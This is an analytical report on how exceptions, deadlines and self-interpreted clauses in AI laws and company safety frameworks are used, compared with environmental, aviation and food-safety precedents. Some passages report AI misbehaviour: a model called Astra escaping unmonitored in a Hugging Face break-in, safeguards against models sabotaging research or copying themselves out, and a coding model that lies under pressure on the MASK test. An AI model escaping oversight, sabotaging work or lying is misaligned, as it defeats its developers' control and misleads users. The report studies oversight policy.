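| Colorado | The whole law | A fixed date, moved twice | Older laws against discrimination |
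| New York | The whole law | A fixed date | California's similar law, for most of the same companies |

South Korea's approach seems better than Colorado's for an unclear law, because companies have to start complying and the government hears about their difficulties. It would be even better if the ministry kept investigating and waived only the fines.

### Deadlines that companies set themselves

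Companies have also missed voluntary deadlines. The sixteen companies that signed the pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks included twelve companies. Only ten were original signatories, because Magic and Nvidia had joined after Seoul. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the six original signatories missing from the list.

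xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. It covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, so it spared every model xAI had at the time. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025, and published the framework in August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its most capable model.

Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. It argued that the short interval led to rushed and less informative tests. This may be right, and a three-day delay is trivial, but the longer interval also made the deadline easier to meet.

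Nobody could fine these companies for missing the deadline, and missing it did not stop any of them from releasing models. The main consequence was criticism, mostly of the well-known companies. The state laws change this for large developers, since one that never publishes a framework now breaks the law in California.

### Arguments for and against more time

The best argument for postponing the high-risk rules was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets only broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (European Parliament's research service, 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management,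 in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

Without standards, a small medical software company would have had to guess what the law required and perhaps rebuild its product a year later. Applying the rules on schedule would have burdened companies that tried to comply, while those that ignored the law would have faced little risk of enforcement, because many EU countries had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for it.

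Nobody knows when the standards will be ready. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the support they needed, or on a final deadline if that came first. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if important standards are still missing in late 2027, the argument for delay will be as strong as it was in 2026. Some members of the standards committees work for companies that the rules will cover and that benefit when the standards are late, though nothing suggests that these members have slowed the work on purpose.

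Postponing a deadline also leads companies to expect further postponements. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but in November the Commission proposed one. Companies that had paid consultants and lawyers to prepare for August 2026 ended up worse off than those that had waited, so more companies will probably wait next time.

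Some critics think that the extra time solves nothing. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mainly postponed these demands, leaving them largely unchanged. Supporters of strict rules could also object to the delay, because people who are refused a job or a loan by faulty software get no protection from the Act in the meantime.

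A cut-off date can also encourage companies to release a product early, with less testing, so that the older rules apply. There is little sign that AI developers did this in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cut-off for general-purpose models, although launching before it would have given the company two more years to comply. The date may have made no difference to OpenAI because GPT-5 came from an older pre-training run, but the company hasn't said. The incentive will be stronger in late 2027, because the exemption for high-risk systems can be permanent.

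### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-documented case of grandfathering is in American air pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments required new power plants to meet strict pollution limits, usually by installing expensive equipment. Existing plants were mostly exempt. Adding controls to an old plant costs more than designing them into a new one, and many legislators expected the old plants to close within a few decades.

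The exemption ended if the owner "modified" the plant, meaning any physical change or change in operation that increased its pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement", so replacing a worn valve would not trigger the rules for new plants. Neither Congress nor the agency defined "routine" precisely.

Owners could therefore keep an old plant running by replacing its parts. In the late 1980s the Wisconsin Electric Power Company planned to renovate a coal plant so that its five units, which dated from 1935 to 1950, could run until about 2010. The company called the work routine, but the EPA disagreed. In 1990 a federal appeals court sided with the agency, noting how large and unusual the project was. The ruling left the EPA and the courts to judge each project by its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost.

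For most of the 1990s the agency did little to enforce the rule. Then in November 1999 the government sued seven utilities, alleging that for many years they had carried out major projects and treated them as maintenance. The utilities replied that the whole industry did this kind of work and that the EPA had known about it for decades. Their reading of the rule looked reasonable because the agency had gone so long without objecting.

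In August 2003 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against the utility Ohio Edison over 11 projects at its Sammis plant that had cost about $136 million. The same month, the EPA under President George W. Bush issued a rule that would have exempted equipment replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute covers "any physical change". In 2007 American Electric Power, one of the companies sued in 1999, agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls at 16 plants.

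By then many of the plants were more than 40 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that in 2010, generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.7 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units.

These figures don't prove that the exemption kept old plants open. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, so utilities needed fewer new plants, and an old coal plant with its construction costs paid off is cheap to run. Economists have tried to separate these causes:

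- Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983, using a statistical model that estimated the age of their equipment, their emissions and the strictness of regulation together. They found that stricter rules for new plants made the average utility's equipment a little over three years older. They found no statistically significant effect on total emissions.
- List, Millimet and McHone (2004) studied factories in New York State from 1980 to 1990. They compared polluting and cleaner industries, in counties with stricter and looser versions of the rules. The stricter rules discouraged owners from modifying old factories, but the researchers found little evidence that these factories stayed open longer.
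- Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) compared coal plants that stood to lose their exemption with plants that already had pollution controls, before and after the government stepped up enforcement in the late 1990s. Owners of the vulnerable plants invested less in them. Fuel efficiency and emissions showed no clear change.
- Bialek, Gregory and Revesz more recently compared individual coal boilers with and without the exemption. Exempt boilers ran more and were less likely to retire.

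The studies agree most that owners avoided changes that might end their exemption. The evidence that old plants lasted longer is more mixed, though the two studies that looked directly at power plants' age or retirement both found that they did. None of the studies could run an experiment, and exempt plants differ from newer ones in other ways besides their legal status.

Congress partly solved the problem in 1990 by capping power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions and letting owners trade permits. The cap covered old plants as well as new ones, so owners could no longer avoid all the cost by leaving a plant unchanged. Some old plants kept other advantages. In 2025, President Trump gave many coal plants emergency exemptions from newer limits on toxic pollution.

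General-purpose AI models are unlikely to repeat this history, because developers replace them within a year or two. High-risk software is more likely to, because governments and banks often keep computer systems for decades, and the AI Act's exemption ends when the design changes significantly. A bank that finds its old credit-scoring system treats some applicants unfairly might make a small patch instead of properly redesigning the system, because a redesign would trigger all the duties for high-risk systems. The 2030 deadline prevents this for systems intended for public authorities, and legislators could have set one for private users too.

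### Cockpit alerts and untested chemicals

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators found that faulty sensor readings had set off several confusing warnings at once. In December 2020 Congress required new airliners to have a modern system that helps pilots identify and prioritise warnings, but exempted any model that regulators certified within two years. Boeing expected two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, to be certified before the deadline, but neither was.

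Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX would be safer with the same cockpit in all of them. Relatives of the crash victims wanted Congress to keep the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions, but required Boeing to add two safety improvements to the MAX 10 and later to the MAX aircraft already in service. One is a better check on the sensor reading that was wrong in both crashes. Unlike this exemption, the AI Act's postponement gave the public little in return.

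The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set no deadline for existing products. Manufacturers had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without any tests. To restrict one, the agency had to prove that it posed an unreasonable risk, often without the data it needed. In nearly 40 years it restricted only five of these chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1991, a court overturned most of its ban on asbestos.

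In 2016, after a long delay, Congress ordered the EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with the most worrying. During the delay, a company that developed a safer substitute had to put it through a review that the older product had skipped. An AI company that builds a fairer hiring tool after December 2027 will be at a similar disadvantage to rivals still selling older ones.

### xAI's "temporary" turbines

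In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't supply enough power straight away, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without air pollution permits. The Shelby County Health Department, which enforces air quality rules there, held that the turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than 364 days.

This view resembles a federal exception for "nonroad engines", which include portable engines, such as a generator on a building site, that stay in one place for less than 12 months. Operators can't restart the 12 months by swapping engines, because the time the first engine spent at the site counts toward its replacement's limit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, argued that large turbines had never qualified and that xAI needed permits before it turned them on.

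By spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on the site, enough to power a city. The mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were running, but thermal images that the law centre published in April showed at least 33 giving off heat. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods already had poor air and high rates of asthma.

xAI had applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines. The health department granted it on 2 July, with limits on emissions, and xAI said that it would remove the others. Environmental groups appealed. In January 2026 the EPA, in a new rule on turbine emissions, rejected the idea that turbines like these could count as nonroad engines, so even temporary ones need permits.

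xAI had meanwhile installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second Memphis data centre. Mississippi's regulator also treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and let them run for up to a year without a permit. In March 2026 it approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April over those already running.

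If the EPA's reading of the law is right, no exception covered xAI's turbines in Memphis and the company broke the law, though it could reply that the local regulator had agreed with it. If the county's original reading was right, the exception applied, but xAI's use of it still defeated its purpose, because a group of turbines that powers a data centre around the clock is a power plant. The one-year limit did little to contain the effects because AI develops so quickly. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus and released it before it had a permit for any of the turbines, and it released Grok 4 a week after getting one.

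## Exceptions a company decides for itself

A company can avoid a duty in its own safety framework even if the framework contains no exceptions, because the company interprets, applies and can rewrite the text. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model with "advanced hacking ability". The company could argue that the phrase covers only models that hack without human help. It could accept a broader meaning but conclude from its tests that the model lacks the ability. Or it could amend the framework before releasing the model so that the requirement covers fewer models.

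Outsiders can read an unclear clause and compare an amended framework with the old one. They have much more trouble checking a company's conclusion that its model falls short of a capability threshold, because the company runs most of the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises.

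### OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. For large-scale internal use of such a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. These safeguards should, for example, stop a model from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

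OpenAI did not apply the full safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

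The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The requirement appears in a table that lists capabilities, their risks and the safeguards against those risks. The risks column describes the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column lists the requirement without that condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and his reading is more natural than OpenAI's.

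OpenAI's factual claim is also uncertain. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on rough substitutes. Its report describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity partly because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

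If the clause did apply, OpenAI probably breached it. The company conceded that it monitored internal use only by reviewing activity afterwards, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

The Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53 and argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. No court appears to have ruled on what the clause means.

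### Google's updated Deep Think

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the difference comes from the extra thinking time. But an earlier version of Deep Think had scored about 45%, so the update itself looks like a material increase.

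When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

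The Midas Project is the only source for Google's replies. If they are accurate, Google may have kept its promise, because the quoted clause requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. However, Google's first answer relied on tests of a model that performed far worse, which is hard to reconcile with the clause. For a week, people outside the company could not tell whether it had tested the version they were using.

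### Releases under a milder label

In 2023 Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each released a model without a report and said the type of release was the reason. xAI made a similar argument about a MASK-based limit in its own framework. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure.

| | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 |
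|---|---|---|---|
| What had the company promised? | A report on each significant new model | The same | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK |
| What did it do? | Released the model in March without a report, and opened it to all users within days | Released the model to software developers in April without a report | Released the model in August, a week after publishing the limit, with a score of 71.9% |
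| How did it explain this? | The release was "experimental" | The model was "not a frontier model" | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
| What followed? | A short report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promises, which it denied | Some safety results on a web page a month later | A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% |

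"Experimental" fairly describes a trial with a few hundred testers, but not a product open to everyone. OpenAI had a better case, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3, which OpenAI released with a full report two days later. But the 2023 promise covered models more powerful than those available at the time, such as GPT-4, so it covered GPT-4.1. xAI's explanation is the weakest. Coding agents often work with little supervision, so a tendency to lie may matter more in them than in a chatbot, as Gallagher argues.

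SB 53 now makes the first two labels less useful. A developer has to publish a report on any new model above the compute threshold, whatever it calls the model. It could still argue that an "experimental" release is primarily for evaluation and so doesn't count as deployment, but that argument would be hard to make if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

### Anthropic's security standard

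Anthropic changed its policy shortly before having to comply with it. The policy set a security standard, called ASL-3, for models that might substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The standard required the company to protect these models' weights against most attackers, including its own employees.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered employees who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time. Anthropic said it already had some protections against insiders and would expand them as it prepared for the next security level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change, noting that the exclusion might cover a large share of the company's staff, but Anthropic kept the amended standard.

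Protecting weights from trusted engineers is very difficult, so it is reasonable to leave this to a higher level, but it was just as difficult when Anthropic wrote the original standard. Anthropic amended the standard before the release, so the release complied with the policy. The timing suggests that the company would have struggled to meet the old wording, though it did not say so.

SB 53's duty to justify material changes would cover an amendment like this only if it changed the framework that the developer publishes under the law. Even then, the developer could amend a safeguard on the day of a release and explain why a month later, and the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

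### What the laws leave to the company's judgement

SB 53 explicitly lets developers redact the documents they publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

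Suppose a developer redacts the exact prompts that defeat its filters. This protects the public, and readers still learn that the filters can fail. The developer could also cite public safety to redact the fact that the filters failed in a third of tests, but readers would then lose the most important finding. The developer decides what to redact without asking the state. It must keep the original, though, so the Attorney General can at least look for it in an investigation.

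The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to the California Assembly analysis. It applies only to statements. If a court decided that OpenAI had misread its own framework, the company's public assurance that it had complied might still be lawful, but its failure to follow the framework would violate the law. The size of the penalty would depend on how severe the violation was.

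SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The California Legislature didn't define this term, but each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. One company could judge by extra training computation and another by test scores, so the same update might require a report from one and not the other. A developer that concludes an update is not substantial doesn't have to tell anyone.

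The EU AI Act lets companies judge whether their own systems are high-risk. It lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, but under Article 6(3) a system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
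- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. Software that checks whether job applications are complete would probably be exempt, while software that ranks applicants would not. A tool that shortens each application to five lines for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider could call this preparation, but what the tool leaves out may influence who gets an interview, and selecting the applicant's main strengths could count as profiling.

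The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to regulators on request. Regulators can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The provider's duties make this exemption much easier to check than a developer's unreported decision under SB 53.

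### When a company's promises become law

Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" risks a civil penalty as well as the criticism it risked before. The penalty makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company.

Suppose Company A promises 200 hours of testing by outside experts before each release, while Company B promises "appropriate" testing. Company A stops after 190 hours because of a deadline, and Company B stops after 20. Company A has broken its framework even though it did far more testing. A court might decide that 20 hours was not "appropriate", but the Attorney General would first have to prove what an appropriate amount was. Company A's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to adopt Company B's vaguer wording.

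Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal commitments from their more detailed policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it needs under the European Code of Practice.

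The two OpenAI documents describe nearly the same level of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework lists specific requirements for that level, including the disputed safeguards against misalignment. In the newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to doing so. The newer document also has a firmer rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI determines what is acceptable.

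If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, critics could still accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework. Such a release would probably not violate SB 53 by itself. A false claim to have followed the framework might, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. The laws define catastrophic risk and covered models differently from the companies' own policies. A separate voluntary policy also lets a company try an ambitious safeguard without being fined if it doesn't work. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators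 to set them.

That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but it doesn't remove the incentive to promise less in the document the state can enforce. The public texts can't show whether this incentive motivated either company, and most frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, measured how much the frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it gives supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

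Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and whether they work | 21% | 54% |
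| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |

The ceiling matters more than the low scores because it shows that companies could commit to much more by copying each other. The gap is largest in governance, where improvement doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

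Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. All the frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold the companies to account.

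The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company with good practices and a short framework would do badly. They checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and the scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement. They acknowledge that mature industries are a demanding standard for a field this new. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance.

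### OpenAI rewrites its framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

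In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company began tightening its controls without waiting for proof.

It is less clear whether OpenAI then did everything its framework required. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let some training and evaluation continue under stricter security. It could argue that the new security rules were the safeguards the framework required. Because the framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, OpenAI was both writing the standard and deciding when its own safeguards met it.

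OpenAI's new monitoring rules are more precise than much of the old framework. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But OpenAI announced them in a blog post rather than in its framework under SB 53, so it may be able to relax them without publishing a justification.

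OpenAI was still using its existing Preparedness Framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. It announced its outside assessors and an overview of its safeguards in November, but by early December it did not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework.

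Who applies the current one is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Food additives "generally recognised as safe"

American food companies decided for themselves whether a safety rule applied to them long before AI companies did. Since 1958, a company has needed the FDA's approval to use a new food additive. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. Congress wanted to spare ingredients such as salt and vinegar a pointless review.

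A company can determine that a new substance is GRAS, usually with the help of experts it hires, and start selling it without telling the FDA. The agency has accepted voluntary notices since the late 1990s. If a company sends one, the FDA reviews the evidence and replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient. A company that expects the second reply can withdraw its notice and still sell the substance if it still considers it GRAS.

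Nobody knows how many substances companies have introduced without notice, but researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, estimated in 2011 that there were about 1,000. In 2013 Neltner and colleagues examined the 451 notices that companies had submitted between 1997 and 2012. In every case, the people who judged the substance safe worked for the manufacturer or its consultants, or sat on a panel that one of them had chosen. Companies had volunteered these judgments for review, so the ones they didn't submit were probably no more independent.

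The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2010 that the FDA's oversight did not ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations. The FDA generally had no information about determinations that companies did not report to it. It had not issued guidance on conflicts of interest among the companies' experts, and it did not systematically reconsider older determinations as new evidence appeared. The GAO recommended requiring companies to give the FDA basic information about every determination.

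In 2022 about 390 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product from the meal company Daily Harvest, and more than 130 of them went to hospital. Investigators suspected an unusual ingredient, tara flour. The FDA had not reviewed the flour before it went on sale, and in 2024 the agency concluded that it did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

The system has advantages, since most of these substances are probably harmless and the FDA's earlier process for confirming GRAS status could take years. The agency can act against a substance it considers unsafe, and a company that sells one can be sued. But someone has to discover the problem first, often after people have eaten the product.

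A federal court upheld the voluntary notice system in 2021. In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to declare substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without notifying the agency, and later that year the FDA added a rule requiring notice to its agenda. Companies could challenge such a rule in court, because the 1958 law exempts GRAS substances from approval and doesn't mention notice.

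On paper, the food exemption is stricter than the discretion in AI frameworks, because the law requires general agreement among experts, so a company can't rely on its own opinion alone. But if the company doesn't notify the FDA, the agency can't check whether experts agree. Similarly, California can't check a developer's decision that a model update is not "substantial", because it doesn't learn of the decision.

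## How to keep an exception within its purpose

Legislators and companies can use nine tools to keep an exception within its purpose: a purpose test, a burden of proof on the party using the exception, compulsory notice, rules against splitting and relabelling, duties that still apply under the exception, a public record, a cap on total use, an expiry date and an outside decision-maker. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for the pesticide methyl bromide combined most of them, and the exempted amount fell from thousands of tonnes to almost nothing over twenty years.

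### The critical-use exemption for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also damages the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects. The treaty required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for certain uses such as those that qualified as critical.

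The criteria are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Even then, a country could produce or import more only if:

- growers had taken every feasible step to reduce their use and the resulting emissions;
- existing stocks could not meet the need;
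- the country was making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives.

Each approval covered one year's use, so countries had to keep applying. They submitted nominations by 24 January, under the timetable in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. An international committee of technical experts reviewed the nominations and could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. The treaty's members then decided at their annual meeting. According to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), from TEAP, the treaty's technical advisers, the committee used the last approved amount as its baseline. It did not review whether a market would suffer, because each country judged that for itself.

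The amounts below are in tonnes. The stockpile figures come from the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

| Year | Exemptions worldwide | Exemptions for the United States | US stockpile at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 12,994 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 | 7,941 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 | 4,271 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 1,803 |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 | 627 |
| 2015 | 745 | 377 | 158 |
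| 2017 | 290 | 0 | No figure |
| 2021 | 70 | 0 | No figure |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | No figure |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | No figure |

The total rose in 2015 because developing countries then needed exemptions too. By 2025 only Canada had one, for a strawberry nursery. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to apply for an exemption for 2026. In June 2025, Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* reported that Canada's pesticide regulator had cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

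Critics thought the early exemptions were far too generous. For 2005, the treaty's members approved 86% of what countries had requested. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, had warned that considering economic difficulties would allow more use. The sociologist Gareau compares the exemptions with those for CFCs, a group of chemicals banned earlier, and argues that the test had shifted from the welfare of society to the market performance of particular users.

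The American stockpile was the most serious problem. At the start of every year from 2005 to 2009, American companies held more methyl bromide than the country's exemption for that year. The criteria allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need, yet the United States produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005.

Other countries couldn't easily object because they didn't know how big the stockpile was. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, spent two years seeking the figures. The EPA released them in 2006, after chemical companies dropped lawsuits to keep them private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*. NRDC's *Chemical Companies Rake in Millions Producing Unnecessary Ozone-Depleting Chemical* (2006) called on the treaty's members to block new production.

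The EPA replied that growers needed a reserve in case production stopped, and that the stockpile was shrinking by about 20% a year. TEAP also accepts that some stock is normal and that private owners might not make theirs available to critical users. These points justify a reserve, but hardly one larger than a full year's exemption.

Better alternatives probably explain much of the later decline, and it is hard to say how much the exemption's design contributed. Yearly applications didn't guarantee progress, since Australia's exemption stayed at 29 to 30 tonnes from 2015 to 2023. But the treaty's separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods, has no cap and needs no yearly approval. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes under it in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9*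 (2026). That is roughly 2,000 times the amount exempted for critical uses that year. The difference in rules explains only part of the gap, because quarantine treatment also has a stronger justification in stopping pests from spreading between countries.

### Purpose tests and the burden of proof

A purpose test compares what the user of an exception did with what someone pursuing its stated purpose would have done. It works against relabelling, because a new label doesn't change the conduct. The International Court of Justice applied such a test to Japan's research whaling, but its ruling came nine years after the programme began. The test also leaves honest users unsure whether a court will agree that their conduct fits the purpose. Writing a plan before the work starts reduces this uncertainty and gives the court something to compare the conduct with.

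Strict interpretation means reading an unclear exception narrowly. It works well with a rule that whoever relies on an exception must prove it applies, since they usually have the evidence. If OpenAI's framework had included both rules, the company would probably have had to apply the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had no robust test to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

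The methyl bromide rules show how easily this burden can weaken. A 2005 draft handbook from the Ozone Secretariat put the "onus" on each country to supply enough information. But under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*, a country's own request deserved "particular consideration" if the committee lacked a technical and economic justification for its recommendation, so doubt could favour the applicant. A strict burden, however, may exclude a university laboratory that deserves an exception but cannot afford the evidence for it.

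### Splitting and relabelling

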